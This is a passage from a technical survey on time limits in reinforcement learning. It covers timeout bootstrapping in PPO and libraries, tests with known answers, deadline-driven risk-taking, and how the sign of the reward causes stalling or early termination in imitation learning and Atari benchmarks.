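Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a four-legged robot to walk over slopes, stairs and obstacles. They trained the final policy on 4,096 simulated robots at once in under 20 minutes. They updated the policy after every 24 steps per robot, but an episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. A full episode therefore spanned about 42 updates, and timeouts could occur anywhere in a batch.

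The critic had no clock in its input, so it could learn to predict falls but not timeouts. Rudin and colleagues found that many existing PPO programs avoided the problem by assuming that an environment never times out, or does so only on the last step of a batch. Their own batches were too short for that assumption.

On both flat and rough terrain, training with the correction greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20% compared with training without it. The robots could still learn to walk without the correction, which helps explain why the mistake persists in working software.

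These gains contrast with the large Google experiment by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which found no visible benefit from treating timeouts specially with 1,000-step limits. Rudin and colleagues used the same step limit and the same discount factor of 0.99, so episode length can't explain the difference. The tasks, batch sizes and exact corrections all differed, and neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered. A designer therefore can't safely assume that a 1,000-step limit makes the error harmless.

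Correcting the reward counts the value twice if the advantage code already bootstraps through truncations, and the difference in the example becomes $+99$. The program must add the value after scaling or clipping the rewards, because the critic's estimates are in the units of the processed reward. Clipping rewards to at most 1 afterwards would remove almost all of the correction. Reported scores should come from the original rewards.

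The added value also has to belong to the right state. Rudin and colleagues describe adding the expected future reward but don't specify which state the critic evaluates. When the software has already reset the environment, a convenient substitute is $V(s)$, the value of the state before the last action, which the program computed when it chose that action. Compared with the correct target, this introduces an error of

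$$\gamma\,[\,V(s) - V(s')\,]$$

For a steady gait, the error is close to zero, so the substitute is much better than the value of the starting state. But if the last action makes the robot stumble and the value drops from 100 to 40, the target is 59.4 too high. These errors may largely cancel over many timeouts, because the time limit stops the robot at arbitrary points in its stride. The policy still learns nothing about where the last action led, because $V(s')$ no longer appears in the calculation.

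### What popular libraries do

Stable-Baselines3 corrected its handling of timeouts in stages. In February 2021 it fixed a bug that stored the wrong final observation in the replay buffer. It added timeout handling for off-policy algorithms in July 2021 and for on-policy algorithms such as PPO in January 2022. Reproducing an older result therefore requires knowing which version produced it.

The question took longer to settle in CleanRL, a library that puts each algorithm in a single readable file. In *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, the contributor Josh00-Lu proposed recording the final observation, dropping the bootstrap term in $\delta$ only at termination, and stopping the backward sum at any ending. In the discussion, one user reported that CleanRL had done much worse than Stable-Baselines3 on their environment until they added the missing bootstrap,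 after which the two matched. Another reported the same result on a simulated quadrotor, where the agent without the fix had also forgotten what it had learned.

Someone else in the discussion found little improvement on standard simulated robots but a benefit in tasks with frequent timeouts. CleanRL's maintainer had left the correction out partly because his own broad evaluation had shown no difference. He also pointed to the extra computation needed to run the critic again on the final observations. Another contributor said that he had wanted to stay faithful to the original PPO code. The proposal later became a separate file so that users could choose between the faithful and corrected versions. It was still open in June 2024.

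The user reports are informal, and people who saw a large improvement were more likely to join the discussion. But the reports fit the earlier calculations, because frequent timeouts make the error larger. The extra computation should usually be small. With a 1,000-step limit, at most one step in a thousand needs an extra evaluation, and the program can evaluate all the final observations in a batch.

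The newer *rl-triton* library states the two-mask rule explicitly and requires the caller to supply the next state's value after a truncation, but it can't check that the value comes from the right state. Handling truncations correctly also makes the calculation somewhat slower. In the library's tests on one graphics processor, its GAE routine was 2.36 times as fast as a compiled baseline when there were no truncations and 1.7 times as fast when there were. The slowdown matters little for most users, because even a slow GAE loop took only about 2% of a PPO update with a large network.

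Some current tools don't follow this rule. According to *rl-triton*, the fast training library PufferLib still accepts only one `dones` flag per step and has no way to supply a bootstrap value. In such a library, the designer can correct the reward at timeouts instead.

### Tests with known answers

The quickest test needs no training. The designer sets the discount factor to 0.99 and gives the advantage function a short array in which every reward is 1 and every value is 100, with a timeout in the middle and no terminations. All the advantages should be 0. A result of −99 at the timeout means the function treats the timeout as a termination. To check for leakage between episodes, the designer can then change the rewards after the timeout. The advantages before it should stay the same.

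A second test runs the whole training program on an environment with one state, a reward of 1 per step and a 50-step limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic should learn a value of 100. If the code treats timeouts as terminations, the estimate settles near 34 with one-step targets, or near 27 with GAE at $\lambda = 0.95$.

This environment can't show whether the program bootstraps from the starting state by mistake, because its episodes start and end in the same state. The mistake would show up in a slightly different environment, where the first step of each episode earns a reward of $-40$ and leads to a second state in which every step earns 1. The second state is worth 100, and the starting state is worth $-40 + 99 = 59$. The table gives the values that a critic would learn in 50-step episodes with one-step targets.

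| What the program does at a timeout | Value in the one-state test | Value of the second state in the two-state test |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstraps from the final observation | 100 | 100 |
| Treats the timeout as an end | 34 | 33 |
| Bootstraps from the starting observation | 100 | 19 |
| Bootstraps correctly, but learns from the reset step in next-step mode | 98 | 18 |

Code that uses $V(s)$ instead of $V(s')$ would still pass both tests, because the last step begins and ends in the same state. The designer can catch this bug by cutting the limit to one step and starting half of the episodes in each state. The correct values are still 59 and 100, but with the bug the starting state's estimate must satisfy $V = -40 + 0.99V$, which gives −4,000.

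A program that always bootstraps would also pass the tests so far, so at least one test needs an episode that really ends. In the forum post *PPO bug*, a user of the library RLlib gives an example. From state A, the agent either moves to B or ends the episode, with equal probability. B leads to C, and C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.99 and A is worth $0.99^2/2 \approx 0.49$. The user calculated that RLlib's targets would instead push the values of A and B to 0. This is one user's diagnosis, not a confirmed bug, but anyone can repeat the check by hand. Another test should make the task end on the last permitted step, so that both flags are true, and confirm that the program doesn't bootstrap.

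On a realistic task, the designer can plot the critic's average one-step error, $y - V(s)$, against the step number. The overall average isn't enough, because errors at different steps can cancel. For the standing hopper with 1,000-step episodes and timeouts treated as ends, the critic settles at 91. Its error is then about $+0.09$ on each of the first 999 steps and $-90$ on the last. These errors average to zero, but the plot shows a sharp drop at the last step. The designer should plot timeouts and falls separately, because an unexpected fall produces a large negative error even when timeouts are handled correctly.

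The plot can still look normal if the program computes its targets from the wrong observation and the critic has adapted to them. A more independent check is to freeze the policy, let some episodes run past the limit, and compare the critic's estimates with the discounted rewards that follow. If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, running the 459 extra steps calculated earlier leaves out less than 1 point of discounted reward.

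Finally, the designer can freeze the policy and change the time limit. In an open-ended task, the critic should learn the same values whether episodes last 50 steps or 1,000, as long as it sees the same range of states. If the standing hopper's value rises towards 100 as the limit grows, the program is treating timeouts as terminations. If the task has a real deadline, the designer has to compare values with the same amount of time left. A standing hopper with 50 steps left is worth 39.5 under any limit, so if the critic learns a different value, the clock or the termination flag is wrong.

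## Taking risks as time runs out

An agent that plays safe for most of an episode and then gambles at the end may be responding in the best way to the task as the designer stated it, even if its training can look as though it went wrong. A crash with plenty of time left destroys a good chance of success, but an agent that crashes with one step left may lose little.

### Overtaking in the Queue of Cars

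Pardo and colleagues built a small task around this trade-off, called the Queue of Cars. The agent's car is behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. The safe action is to stay in the queue, which moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. The dangerous action is to overtake, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of a collision that ends the episode. Otherwise the car stays where it is. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so without discounting, the value of a situation is the probability of getting there in time.

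Let $V(d,h)$ be the highest achievable probability with $d$ slots to go and $h$ steps left. It is 1 at the exit and 0 if time runs out anywhere else. Working backwards from the deadline gives

$$V(d,h) = \max\begin{cases} 0.5\,V(d-1,h-1) + 0.5\,V(d,h-1) & \text{(queue)} \\ 0.8\,V(d-1,h-1) + 0.1\,V(d,h-1) & \text{(overtake)} \end{cases}$$

When a car is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and queueing with probability 0.5. With two steps left, a car that fails to advance can try again unless it has crashed, so queueing is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$ and overtaking is worth $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

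| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Queue | Overtake | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Overtake |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Queue |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 | Overtake |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 | Queue |

Subtracting one line of the formula from the other shows that overtaking is better when $V(d,h-1)$ is less than three quarters of $V(d-1,h-1)$, that is, when failing to advance on this step would reduce the agent's chances by more than a quarter. At the start of the queue, nine slots from the exit, overtaking is therefore better with up to 12 steps left, and queueing is better with 13 or more.

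The better action depends on how much time is left. An agent that always queues has a 0.2% chance of covering nine slots in nine steps, but a 99% chance in 30. An agent that always overtakes has a 13% chance in nine steps and at most 35% with unlimited time, because each slot carries a one in nine risk of a collision.

An agent without a clock can base its choice only on its position. Suppose it starts two slots from the exit with four steps left. Its best rule is to overtake about 70% of the time in both positions, which gets it to the exit in 80% of episodes and causes a crash in 17%. An agent with a clock queues first and overtakes only if it falls behind. It reaches the exit in 87% of episodes and crashes in 9%, so in this case seeing the deadline roughly halves crashes.

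Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on the full task. The agent learned to choose optimally as time ran down when it could see the clock, but otherwise learned various suboptimal strategies that depended on the random seed. They map how often the agent overtakes in each situation but give no success rates, so the experiment shows how behavior changes without the clock but not how much less often the agent succeeds.

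The same pattern appears in route planning. *R2L* (2025) trains an agent to maximise its probability of reaching a destination within a time budget when travel times are random. At one junction, the agent takes a shorter but potentially riskier route if it has less than about 17 units of time left, and favours a more reliable route if it has more.

### The Hopper's final leap

When Pardo and colleagues trained the Hopper with a 300-step limit and a visible clock, it learned to jump forward just before time ran out, which they call a "photo finish". The Hopper earns reward for forward speed up to step 300, and falling after that does not reduce its reward.

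The torso starts about 1.25 metres above the ground and, in free fall, would take about a third of a second, or 42 steps, to drop to the 0.7-metre threshold. In the last few dozen steps, the robot can therefore trade a safe landing for speed, as long as it doesn't tilt too far.

Suppose the robot earns 3 points per step by hopping normally, while a leap earns 4 points per step for 40 steps and then ends in a fall. The leap gains 40 points over hopping but loses 3 points for every step that would have followed the fall. Without discounting, leaping earns more when 53 or fewer steps remain. If the task continues indefinitely and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the robot should never leap, because the discounted gain is only 33 points and the later hopping it gives up is worth about 200.

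According to Pardo and colleagues, the robot would generally fall if the simulation continued past step 300. The policy has put the robot in a pose that helps it gain distance but is bad for landing, and training gave the policy no reason to prepare for the next hop.

The PPO agent without the clock did not learn the leap because it couldn't tell step 290 from step 100. If an agent reliably gambles just before the limit, that suggests it has some information about the time.

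### When only winning counts

In a timed match, the right amount of risk also depends on the score. McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied this problem for robot soccer in *Thresholded Rewards*. Their team had previously used hand-written rules, such as playing aggressively when losing with less than a minute left. The paper replaces the total reward with a *threshold function* of the final score difference, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin.

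Their simplified match has three strategies. At each step, the chosen strategy determines each team's probability of scoring. The last three columns of the table give the expected final result if the team uses that strategy on the last step.

| Strategy | Team scores | Opponent scores | One goal behind | Tied | One goal ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
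| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The offensive strategy loses a quarter of a goal per step on average, so a team that wanted the best average score would never use it. But if a team is one goal behind on the last step, playing offensively raises its chance of a tie from 5% to 25%, and conceding another goal doesn't change the result. A team one goal ahead should defend.

To find the best strategy earlier in the match, McMillen and Veloso add the steps left and the score difference to the state. They give no reward until the end, apply the threshold function there and work backwards. If $x$ is the score difference and $p^+_a$, $p^-_a$ and $p^0_a$ are the probabilities that strategy $a$ leads to a goal for the team, a goal for the opponent or no goal, then

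$$V_h(x) = \max_a\,[\,p^+_a V_{h-1}(x+1) + p^-_a V_{h-1}(x-1) + p^0_a V_{h-1}(x)\,], \qquad V_0(x) = f(x)$$

where $f$ is the threshold function. With two steps left and the score tied, the balanced strategy is best and is worth $0.05 \times 0.98 - 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.0115$. The value is above zero even though both teams are equally likely to score, because the team can defend a lead or gamble to recover from a deficit on the last step.

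This advantage grows in a longer match. Over 120 steps, a team that always plays the balanced strategy wins 44.2% of the time, loses 44.2% and ties 11.6%. The optimal policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%, for an average result of 0.1457. It generally attacks when well behind and defends when well ahead, and it switches at smaller deficits and leads as time runs out.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random matches in which the opponent was always more likely to score. Maximising the average score difference gave a mean result of −0.0659, while the thresholded policy gave 0.1971. They conclude that their team can win with high probability even against a superior opponent. This overstates the result, because the opponent's scoring probability was at most about 11% higher than the team's, and a mean of 0.1971 is compatible with many losses and ties.

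The exact calculation becomes slow in long matches because the number of combinations of time and score grows with the square of the match length. Ignoring the score until $k$ steps remain reduces the computation. On 60 of the random problems, this method with $k = 80$ gave an average result of 0.1612, compared with 0.1699 for the exact method, and used fewer than half as many states. McMillen (2009), in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, explains this by showing that ignoring the threshold on just one step does far more harm near the end than near the beginning.

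He also tested the approach in a simulated game of Capture the Flag, with 3,000 games against each of six fixed opponent strategies. His team won more games than it lost against all six, although two opponents outscored it on average. Against one of those two, it won 935 games, lost 775 and tied 1,290, while scoring 0.25 fewer points per game than its opponent. It won by an average of 1.04 points and lost by an average of 2.22, as expected of a team that protects its leads and gambles when behind.

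The gains were smaller than predicted against some opponents. Against the other opponent that outscored the team, the average result was 0.0797 instead of the expected 0.1307. McMillen attributes such gaps to the time players need to reach their new positions, which the model leaves out.

In these calculations the opponent doesn't react, although a real one would also attack when behind. *Approximation and Error Bounds for Zero-Sum Stopping Games with Probability Criteria* (2026) studies games in which one player tries to raise the probability of reaching a reward threshold and the other tries to lower it. The goal is to find pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

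An agent may also need the score in its input. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea by adding to the state a running record of past rewards, which they call stock. This lets an agent pursue many goals other than the highest average return, including some for which no fixed rule based on the ordinary state is optimal. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on the stock it started with.

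### Losses the agent never has to pay

The Hopper's leap is attractive because some of its bad consequences come after the episode ends. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when they run out of money or some other resource. Such an agent can't lose more than it has, but the person it works for may have to bear the rest of the loss.

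In one example, an agent has $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin pays $10 or loses $10 with equal probability. Someone who had to cover the full loss would gain nothing on average from the gold coin. But a loss costs the agent only its $1 and ends the game, so on the last round the gold coin gains it $4.50 on average.

With three rounds, starting with the gold coin gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, playing silver every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold gives only about $10 because the agent risks losing nine more rounds of income. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent more cautious, although it still aims to maximise its expected balance.

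Raising the loss on the gold coin from $10 to $1,000 would change nothing for an agent with $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that in such cases the designer has to reward an alternative that can't lead to the unwanted outcome. On the last round, for example, the silver coin would have to pay more than $4.50.

A penalty works if the agent receives it in full. If a collision in the Queue of Cars carries a penalty of $c$ points, overtaking on the last step from the last slot is worth $0.8 - 0.1c$, so queueing is better when $c$ is above 3. But a penalty for falling wouldn't stop the Hopper's leap, because the fall comes after the time limit. The designer would have to reward a balanced pose on the last step or let the episode run long enough to include the landing.

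### Telling the causes apart

Risk-taking in a time-limited task can be the correct response to a real deadline, an error caused by the agent not seeing the clock, or the result of treating a training limit as the end of the task. Three tests help distinguish these cases.

| Cause | Move the deadline | Hide or falsify the clock | Run past the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deadline, handled correctly | The gamble moves with it | The gamble follows the displayed time | Failure may follow, but it doesn't matter for the task |
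| Hidden clock | No change without retraining | There is no clock to change, but training with one corrects the timing of risks | The agent carries on as before |
| Training limit treated as the end, clock visible | The gamble moves with it | The gamble follows the displayed time | Failure may follow, and it matters for the task |

The designer can move the deadline by changing the number of steps in the episode and making the clock show the correct time left. The new limits should lie within the range used in training. An agent that has learned the Queue of Cars should overtake from three slots away when four steps are left and stay in the queue when five are left, whether the episode began with 15 steps or 30. If it always starts overtaking the same number of steps into the episode, it may have memorised a schedule.

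The choice of situations matters too. A car two slots from the exit with one step left can't arrive in time whatever it does, so its action is uninformative. The best action can also be the same at all times. McMillen computed a policy for real robot soccer that could choose only between a normal strategy and an extremely defensive one, and it defended whenever the team was ahead, regardless of the time left.

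The designer can falsify the clock by keeping the real deadline and changing only the displayed time. If a hopper with 200 steps left leaps when the clock shows 10, the clock input is causing the leap. If it still leaps near the real end when the clock shows plenty of time, it must be timing the leap from something else, such as the distance covered. *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a manipulation policy by Jia and Chen that depends directly on two time inputs, the remaining time and a time ratio, which let a user change the robot's tempo without retraining it.

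If an agent was trained without a clock, the designer can train a second copy with one. If the copy takes fewer risks early in the episode and succeeds more often, hiding the clock probably caused the early risk-taking. Strong discounting can produce similar behavior. With no deadline, queueing one slot from the exit is worth $0.5/(1-0.5\gamma)$ and overtaking is worth $0.8/(1-0.1\gamma)$, so overtaking is better whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.86. Raising $\gamma$ above that would remove the preference for overtaking, but adding a clock wouldn't.

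Running the agent past the time limit shows the gamble's later consequences, but not whether they matter. A hopper trained for a real 300-step contest and one trained with a mishandled 300-step practice limit could have exactly the same policy and fall at the same point. They differ only in the purpose of the task. If the robot is supposed to keep going, the designer can retrain it without the countdown and with bootstrapping through the limit, which should eliminate the leap.

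### Inferring what the agent is pursuing

In the Queue of Cars, the agent queues with two steps left and overtakes with one because the time left changes which action is more likely to reach the exit. Its reward is the same in both cases, so a late gamble doesn't show that the agent likes risk or has a new goal near the end.

Changing the reward can also change how a team behaves under the same clock. In one variant of Capture the Flag, McMillen made a win by $n$ points worth $n$, while every loss still counted as −1. The leading team never switched to a defensive strategy, because extra points now increased its reward. Against one opponent, the change raised the average margin of victory from 1.34 to 1.76 points but lowered the difference between the probabilities of winning and losing from 0.13 to 0.02. An observer who sees a team attack late in the game has to know the score and the value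 of a larger win to infer the team's aims.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the coin game on five language models available in 2025. When allowed to reason at length, all three reasoning models chose gold first in the three-round game and silver first in the ten-round game. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both, as did the reasoning models when told to keep their reasoning short. The team presents this as a qualitative check, not a statistical result. Because the prompt described the player as rational and intent on maximising expected returns, the choices show that the models could work out the consequences of that goal, but not what risks they would take without that instruction.

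Early caution is equally weak evidence that an agent's objective includes safety. In the Queue of Cars, the agent avoids collisions when it has plenty of time because a collision would stop it from reaching the exit. Its reward has no separate penalty for crashing, so it accepts a 10% chance of a collision once that improves its odds of getting there.

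## Stalling, looping and ending early

An agent can still waste the whole episode even when its software handles the time limit correctly. It may wait, circle through the same few states, or end the episode as soon as possible. This behaviour often follows from the reward, because termination sets all future reward to zero, which can be better or worse than carrying on.

### How the sign of the reward matters

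Suppose an agent earns the same reward $c$ on every step until the task terminates. If the task lasts $n$ more steps, the return is

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}$$

If $c$ is positive, the return grows with $n$, so the agent should prolong the episode. If $c$ is negative, the agent should end the episode as soon as it can. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the first tendency *survival bias* and the second *termination bias*.

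Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never terminates, because every policy gains the same $c/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that can terminate, the constant can change which policy is best, because the agent receives it more times in longer episodes. Designers use this on purpose. The Hopper gets 1 point per step for staying upright, which discourages falling, and the Two-Goal Gridworld gives −1 per move, which favours short routes. The constant causes problems when it is the wrong size or when nobody chose it deliberately.

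### When waiting pays

In an invented task, the agent can either wait or finish on each step. Waiting gives a reward of 0.1, while finishing gives a reward of 5 and terminates the task. The discount factor is 0.99, and the software stops each episode after 50 steps.

If the deadline is real and the agent sees the clock, it should finish on the last step, because finishing earns 5 and waiting earns 0.1. One step earlier, waiting and then finishing is worth $0.1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.05$, slightly more than finishing at once. Waiting is also better at every earlier step, so the agent waits 49 times and finishes on the fiftieth step, for a discounted return of 6.94 from the start of the episode.

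If the limit exists only for training and the agent bootstraps through it, waiting forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. That is twice the reward for finishing, so the agent never finishes.

With a hidden clock and timeouts treated as ends, the agent may keep changing its mind. As long as it usually finishes early, it almost never waits on step 50, so waiting once and then finishing looks worth 5.05. The agent therefore starts to wait. Once it waits through whole episodes, one wait in 50 runs into the timeout and earns nothing afterwards. The estimate for waiting once and then finishing becomes

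$$0.1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{49}{50} \times 5 \approx 4.95$$

and the agent goes back to finishing. Timeouts become rare again, and the preference can flip once more. The two actions look equally good when about one wait in 99 ends in a timeout. An algorithm that changes its policy gradually may settle there, finishing with a probability of about 2.5% on each step, which isn't the best policy with or without a real deadline.

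Bootstrapping corrects the value estimate but doesn't change the behavior that the reward encourages. If the designer wanted the agent to finish, the reward is wrong even though the estimate of 10 is correct. Correcting the timeout handling can even make stalling worse, because treating timeouts as real endings had accidentally penalized waiting.

Finishing at once is the best policy only if the finishing reward $F$ and the waiting reward $w$ satisfy

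$$F\,(1-\gamma) > w$$

In the example, this requires a discount factor below 0.98. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.99 to make the agent more far-sighted would turn an agent that finishes immediately into one that never finishes.

### The Hopper that stood still

The survival bonus helps explain why the Hopper stood still when Pardo and colleagues trained it without a clock or discounting. Standing still for a 300-step episode earns 300 points. If hopping earns 3 points per step, hopping to the end earns 900, but falling before step 100 earns less than standing still. Standing still is therefore safer for an agent that can't hop reliably.

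Standing still isn't the best policy for the Hopper's reward, however, and agents that saw the clock learned to hop and to leap at the end of the episode. In the waiting example, by contrast, an agent with perfect value estimates would still stall. Removing the Hopper's survival bonus would make standing unattractive, but the agent would also lose less reward by falling. Giving the agent the clock addresses the cause more directly.

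### Imitating an expert without ever finishing

In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward, and the sign of the reward can then be a side effect of a formula. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, two common rewards are

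$$-\log(1-D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log D$$

The first reward formula is never negative, and the second is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that imitation learning programs often implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends. The first formula then makes the agent prolong episodes, and the second makes it shorten them, before it has learned anything from the expert.

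The example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, while a looping agent goes back from the middle to the start once before continuing to the goal. With the positive formula, the discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for each step to the middle, 0.477 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for the step back. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's path has a return of 0.77 and the looping path 1.06, so the agent can earn more by looping than by copying the expert. The direct path would have the higher return only if the reward for the step to the middle were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

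Even a perfect discriminator doesn't remove the problem. Jena and colleagues consider one that gives a reward $R$ for every expert action and 0 for everything else. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn $R$. It can also step off the path for 0, step back on for $R$, and repeat this forever. Looping gives a discounted return of $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is almost 50 times the return from finishing.

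The same bias can make a bad imitation method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the recordings of the expert had no influence. On the Hopper, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. This was more than the score from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. A robot that stood upright for 1,000 steps would also score about 1,000, so a good Hopper score doesn't show that the agent has learned from the expert.

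The positive reward failed on tasks that should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people use a virtual-reality headset to steer a simulated robot arm, which had to touch a given block as fast as possible or push one block next to another. An agent trained with the positive reward on 600 demonstrations completely failed to recover the expert's policy.

Formulas that allow negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so most of the agent's steps receive a negative reward, and the agent learns to end the episode instead of improving.

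### A learned reward for having ended

The remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues propose is to stop assuming that an ending is worth zero. When a task terminates, their program adds a move into an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave, and marks it with an extra input that is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The discriminator learns a reward $r_a$ for this state as it does for any other. The value of the last step becomes

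$$r + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

In the three-state example, suppose the agent reaches the ending as often as the expert does, so the discriminator can't distinguish them there and gives $r_a = 0.3$. The absorbing state then adds 29.7 to the final step. The expert's path is worth 30.2 and the looping path 29.9, because looping delays the large reward for having finished. If the expert avoids an ending, as a good hopper avoids falling, the absorbing state is unlike the expert's behaviour and the discriminator gives it little reward.

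With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Computing the value directly from the formula was much less stable in practice than letting the critic learn it step by step.

The program adds the absorbing state only after a termination. Adding it after a timeout would train the discriminator as if the expert had chosen to stop there, which repeats the original mistake of treating a timeout as a termination.

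### Several ways to end

A single absorbing state works less well when a task can end in success or failure. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Only reaching the goal ends these two tasks. GoToDoor has four doors, any of which ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift it must reach a goal without touching lava.

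They trained every agent with PPO, using 1,000 expert episodes of about 10 steps each, and measured success over 20 episodes for each of three random seeds.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant penalty, nothing learned from the expert | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
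| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. The constant penalty solved Empty without any demonstrations, because the only way to stop the penalty was to reach the goal. In GoToDoor the same penalty sent the agent to the nearest door, whatever its colour. (The paper's text gives a success rate of 25% for this case, the table 38%.)

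The absorbing-state agent did badly in GoToDoor, according to Jena and colleagues because it could not tell one kind of ending from another. Every door leads to the same absorbing state, so only the last real step can distinguish the red door from the others, and a large reward for having ended can outweigh that difference. However, Jena and colleagues tested their own PPO version of the method, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had used an algorithm that reuses old data, so the low scores may partly reflect that change.

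Jena and colleagues recommend the reward in the last row, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. Detours then lower the agent's total reward, so it no longer gains by looping. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that this formula makes agents quit early, because most steps look unlike the expert's at the start of training and so get a negative reward. The grid worlds don't resolve the disagreement, because they are short tasks with a goal and the warning is about tasks such as the Hopper, where the agent has to stay alive.

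### Two tests with opposite answers

A biased program can pass a test if its bias happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a pair of tests that differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or end the episode by leaving from the second state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave.

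They ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tests with 15 random seeds. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three are called GAIL in published comparisons, so a researcher who switched libraries could see a large change in performance unrelated to the quality of the imitation.

The tests also exposed a flaw in a program that learns a reward from preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips. The program compared only clips of equal length. Since every step in these tests has the same reward, the clips always tied, and the program learned nothing about whether to stay or leave. The learned reward kept its random starting value, and some agents matched the expert while others did no better than chance.

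### How long an Atari game should last

In games, the length of the time limit also determines what the score measures. Many researchers using the Arcade Learning Environment cap an episode at 5 or 30 minutes. That is 4,500 or 27,000 steps at 60 frames per second, with one decision every four frames. With a discount factor of 0.99, caps this long mainly affect the reported score.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argue against any cap on episode length. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute score is about six times a 5-minute score. Several leading agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when the time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues thought one published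 Atlantis score, 2,311,815 for PPO, was impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

They trained two agents, Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, without a cap and recorded their scores after different amounts of play. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN is their own extension of Rainbow. The percentages below are over 58 games, with a random player at 0% and the human world record at 100%.

| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
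|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No cap | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN beat the world record in no games with a 5-minute cap, one with a 30-minute cap and four with no cap, while the median hardly changed.

Without a time cap, researchers still have to choose a score for games that don't end, and the mean depends heavily on that choice. Rainbow-IQN was still playing Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these games as 200% of the record. Those three games contribute about 10 of the 30.89 points in the mean.

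Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, defends the 30-minute cap. A time limit requires the agent to score quickly as well as survive, and Fan considers unlimited play unreasonable because an agent can circle forever in games like Kangaroo. The uncapped runs give little support to that example, since Rainbow-IQN scored 9,567 in Kangaroo, far below the record of 1,424,600. But the general concern is sound, because an agent that can collect a small reward indefinitely would eventually beat any record.

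A capped score mostly measures how fast a surviving agent earns points, while an uncapped score also measures how long it survives. The human records took several hours of play, so comparing them with 30-minute scores is unfair to the agent.

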